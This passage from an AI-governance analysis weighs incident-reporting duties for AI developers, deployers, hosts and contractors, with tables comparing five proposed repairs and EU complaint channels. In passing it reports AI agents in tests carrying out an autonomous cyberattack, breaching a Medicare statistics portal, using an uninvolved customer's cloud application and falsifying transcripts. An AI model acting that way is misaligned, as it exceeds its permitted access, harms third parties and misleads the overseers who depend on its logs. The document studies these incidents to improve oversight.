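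Roles can also change over a longer period. Suppose the software firm goes bankrupt, and the hospital takes over the triage assistant's code and rewrites the prompt. A year later, a patient's lawyer asks about a rating from before the takeover. The hospital may now be the provider, but it was only the deployer when the assistant produced the rating, and the old prompt may have been lost in the bankruptcy. A law could require the logs and old versions to pass to whoever takes over the product.

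### Five repairs

The table applies five proposed repairs to the four kinds of case.

| Repair | Developer's own models | Open-weight models | Several interacting systems | Mixed or changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty follows control of the system or its logs | Mostly solves it | Solves it only if the operator is known | Partly; each firm has only its own logs | Mostly solves it |
| Joint duties | Adds nothing inside one firm | Does not solve it | Solves it for a few known firms | Solves it if one firm takes the lead |
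| Reports by affected third parties | Helps if they notice | Reveals the harm but not the source | May reveal the pattern | Helps if they notice |
| Duties on hosts | Adds little if the developer is its own host | Solves part of it, on rented servers | Helps to match records | Preserves some records |
| Rules for the whole company | Mostly solves it | Does not solve it | Only if one company runs every system | Covers the company but not its partners |

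A reporting duty based on control would have made OpenAI responsible for reporting the July attack, whatever the legal status of its models, because it could stop the tests and held the transcripts. Google's outside laboratory would have had to report too, if it ran the model. As with the controller test in data protection law, the duty would not depend on a firm's label. But a firm cannot report what it has not noticed, as the false police tip shows. LawAI would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they do not benefit from failing to look for them. The falsified transcripts are a reason to keep a second copy of the logs where the agents cannot reach it.

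If Anthropic and its testing partner had both been responsible for confirming that the test was offline, either could have caught the mistake. But under a joint duty, each firm may wait for the other to report. A law could keep both responsible until one files, and then require the other only to add what it knows. In the hospital's loop, the hospital is the natural lead because it connected the two products. The fuel sellers have no natural lead. Making them share their pricing records could also help them coordinate prices, so a competition authority would have to collect the records from each seller separately.

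**Reports by affected third parties.** Hugging Face's notice was the first public sign of the July attack. In California the public can already report under SB 53, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). The EU opened three channels in August 2026, but a victim like Hugging Face fits badly into all of them, judging by their description in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026):

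| EU channel | Who can use it | Obstacle for the victim of an unknown model |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation, but not anonymously | Excludes breaches of the duties on general-purpose models |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the provider, who may stay anonymous | The victim has no such connection |
| Downstream complaints | Firms that build a system on the model in question | The victim may not use the model, or know which one it was |

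A fourth channel could let victims simply describe what happened, without having to name a model or a breach of the law. The authority could then pass the description to developers and ask whether any of their tests matched it. Reporting should probably be a right and not a duty, since victims may not know that an AI was involved and may already have to report the same attack under cybersecurity law. Victims would also benefit if developers had a duty to notify them. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

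In a 2023 paper for GovAI, Egan and Heim proposed that the US government make computing providers check who their customers are, as banks do. This could help when an attacker runs an open-weight model on rented servers, because the victim could trace the attack to a cloud company, which could name the customer and preserve the records. But the customer may not be the attacker. During the July attack, agents used an application belonging to an uninvolved customer of Modal, a cloud platform, to carry out further activity, so Modal's records would first have pointed to that customer. A provider's duty should therefore begin with preserving evidence and identifying the customer to an authority, without treating the customer as the culprit. This duty would not cover a model that someone runs at home, and if nobody notices the harm from such a model, no reporting duty will produce a report.

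**Rules for the whole company.** LawAI recommends that California apply the reporting duty to the developer, so that a frontier developer would have to report qualifying incidents with any of its foundation models, including internal ones and those still in training. That would remove the argument about the internal model's computing power, and a similar rule in the EU would remove the one about Sol's release date. Even under such a rule, the attack in July might have fallen outside the definition of a critical safety incident. LawAI also recommends making observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack, reportable even if they cause no harm.

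A rule that covers the whole company would still miss incidents at outside firms. Anthropic's partner and Google's outside laboratory were both separate firms, and a developer could move its riskiest tests to a contractor. The law could make the developer responsible for tests done on its behalf and require the contractor to tell the developer at once when something goes wrong. The rule would still not cover someone who downloads an open model and tests it independently.
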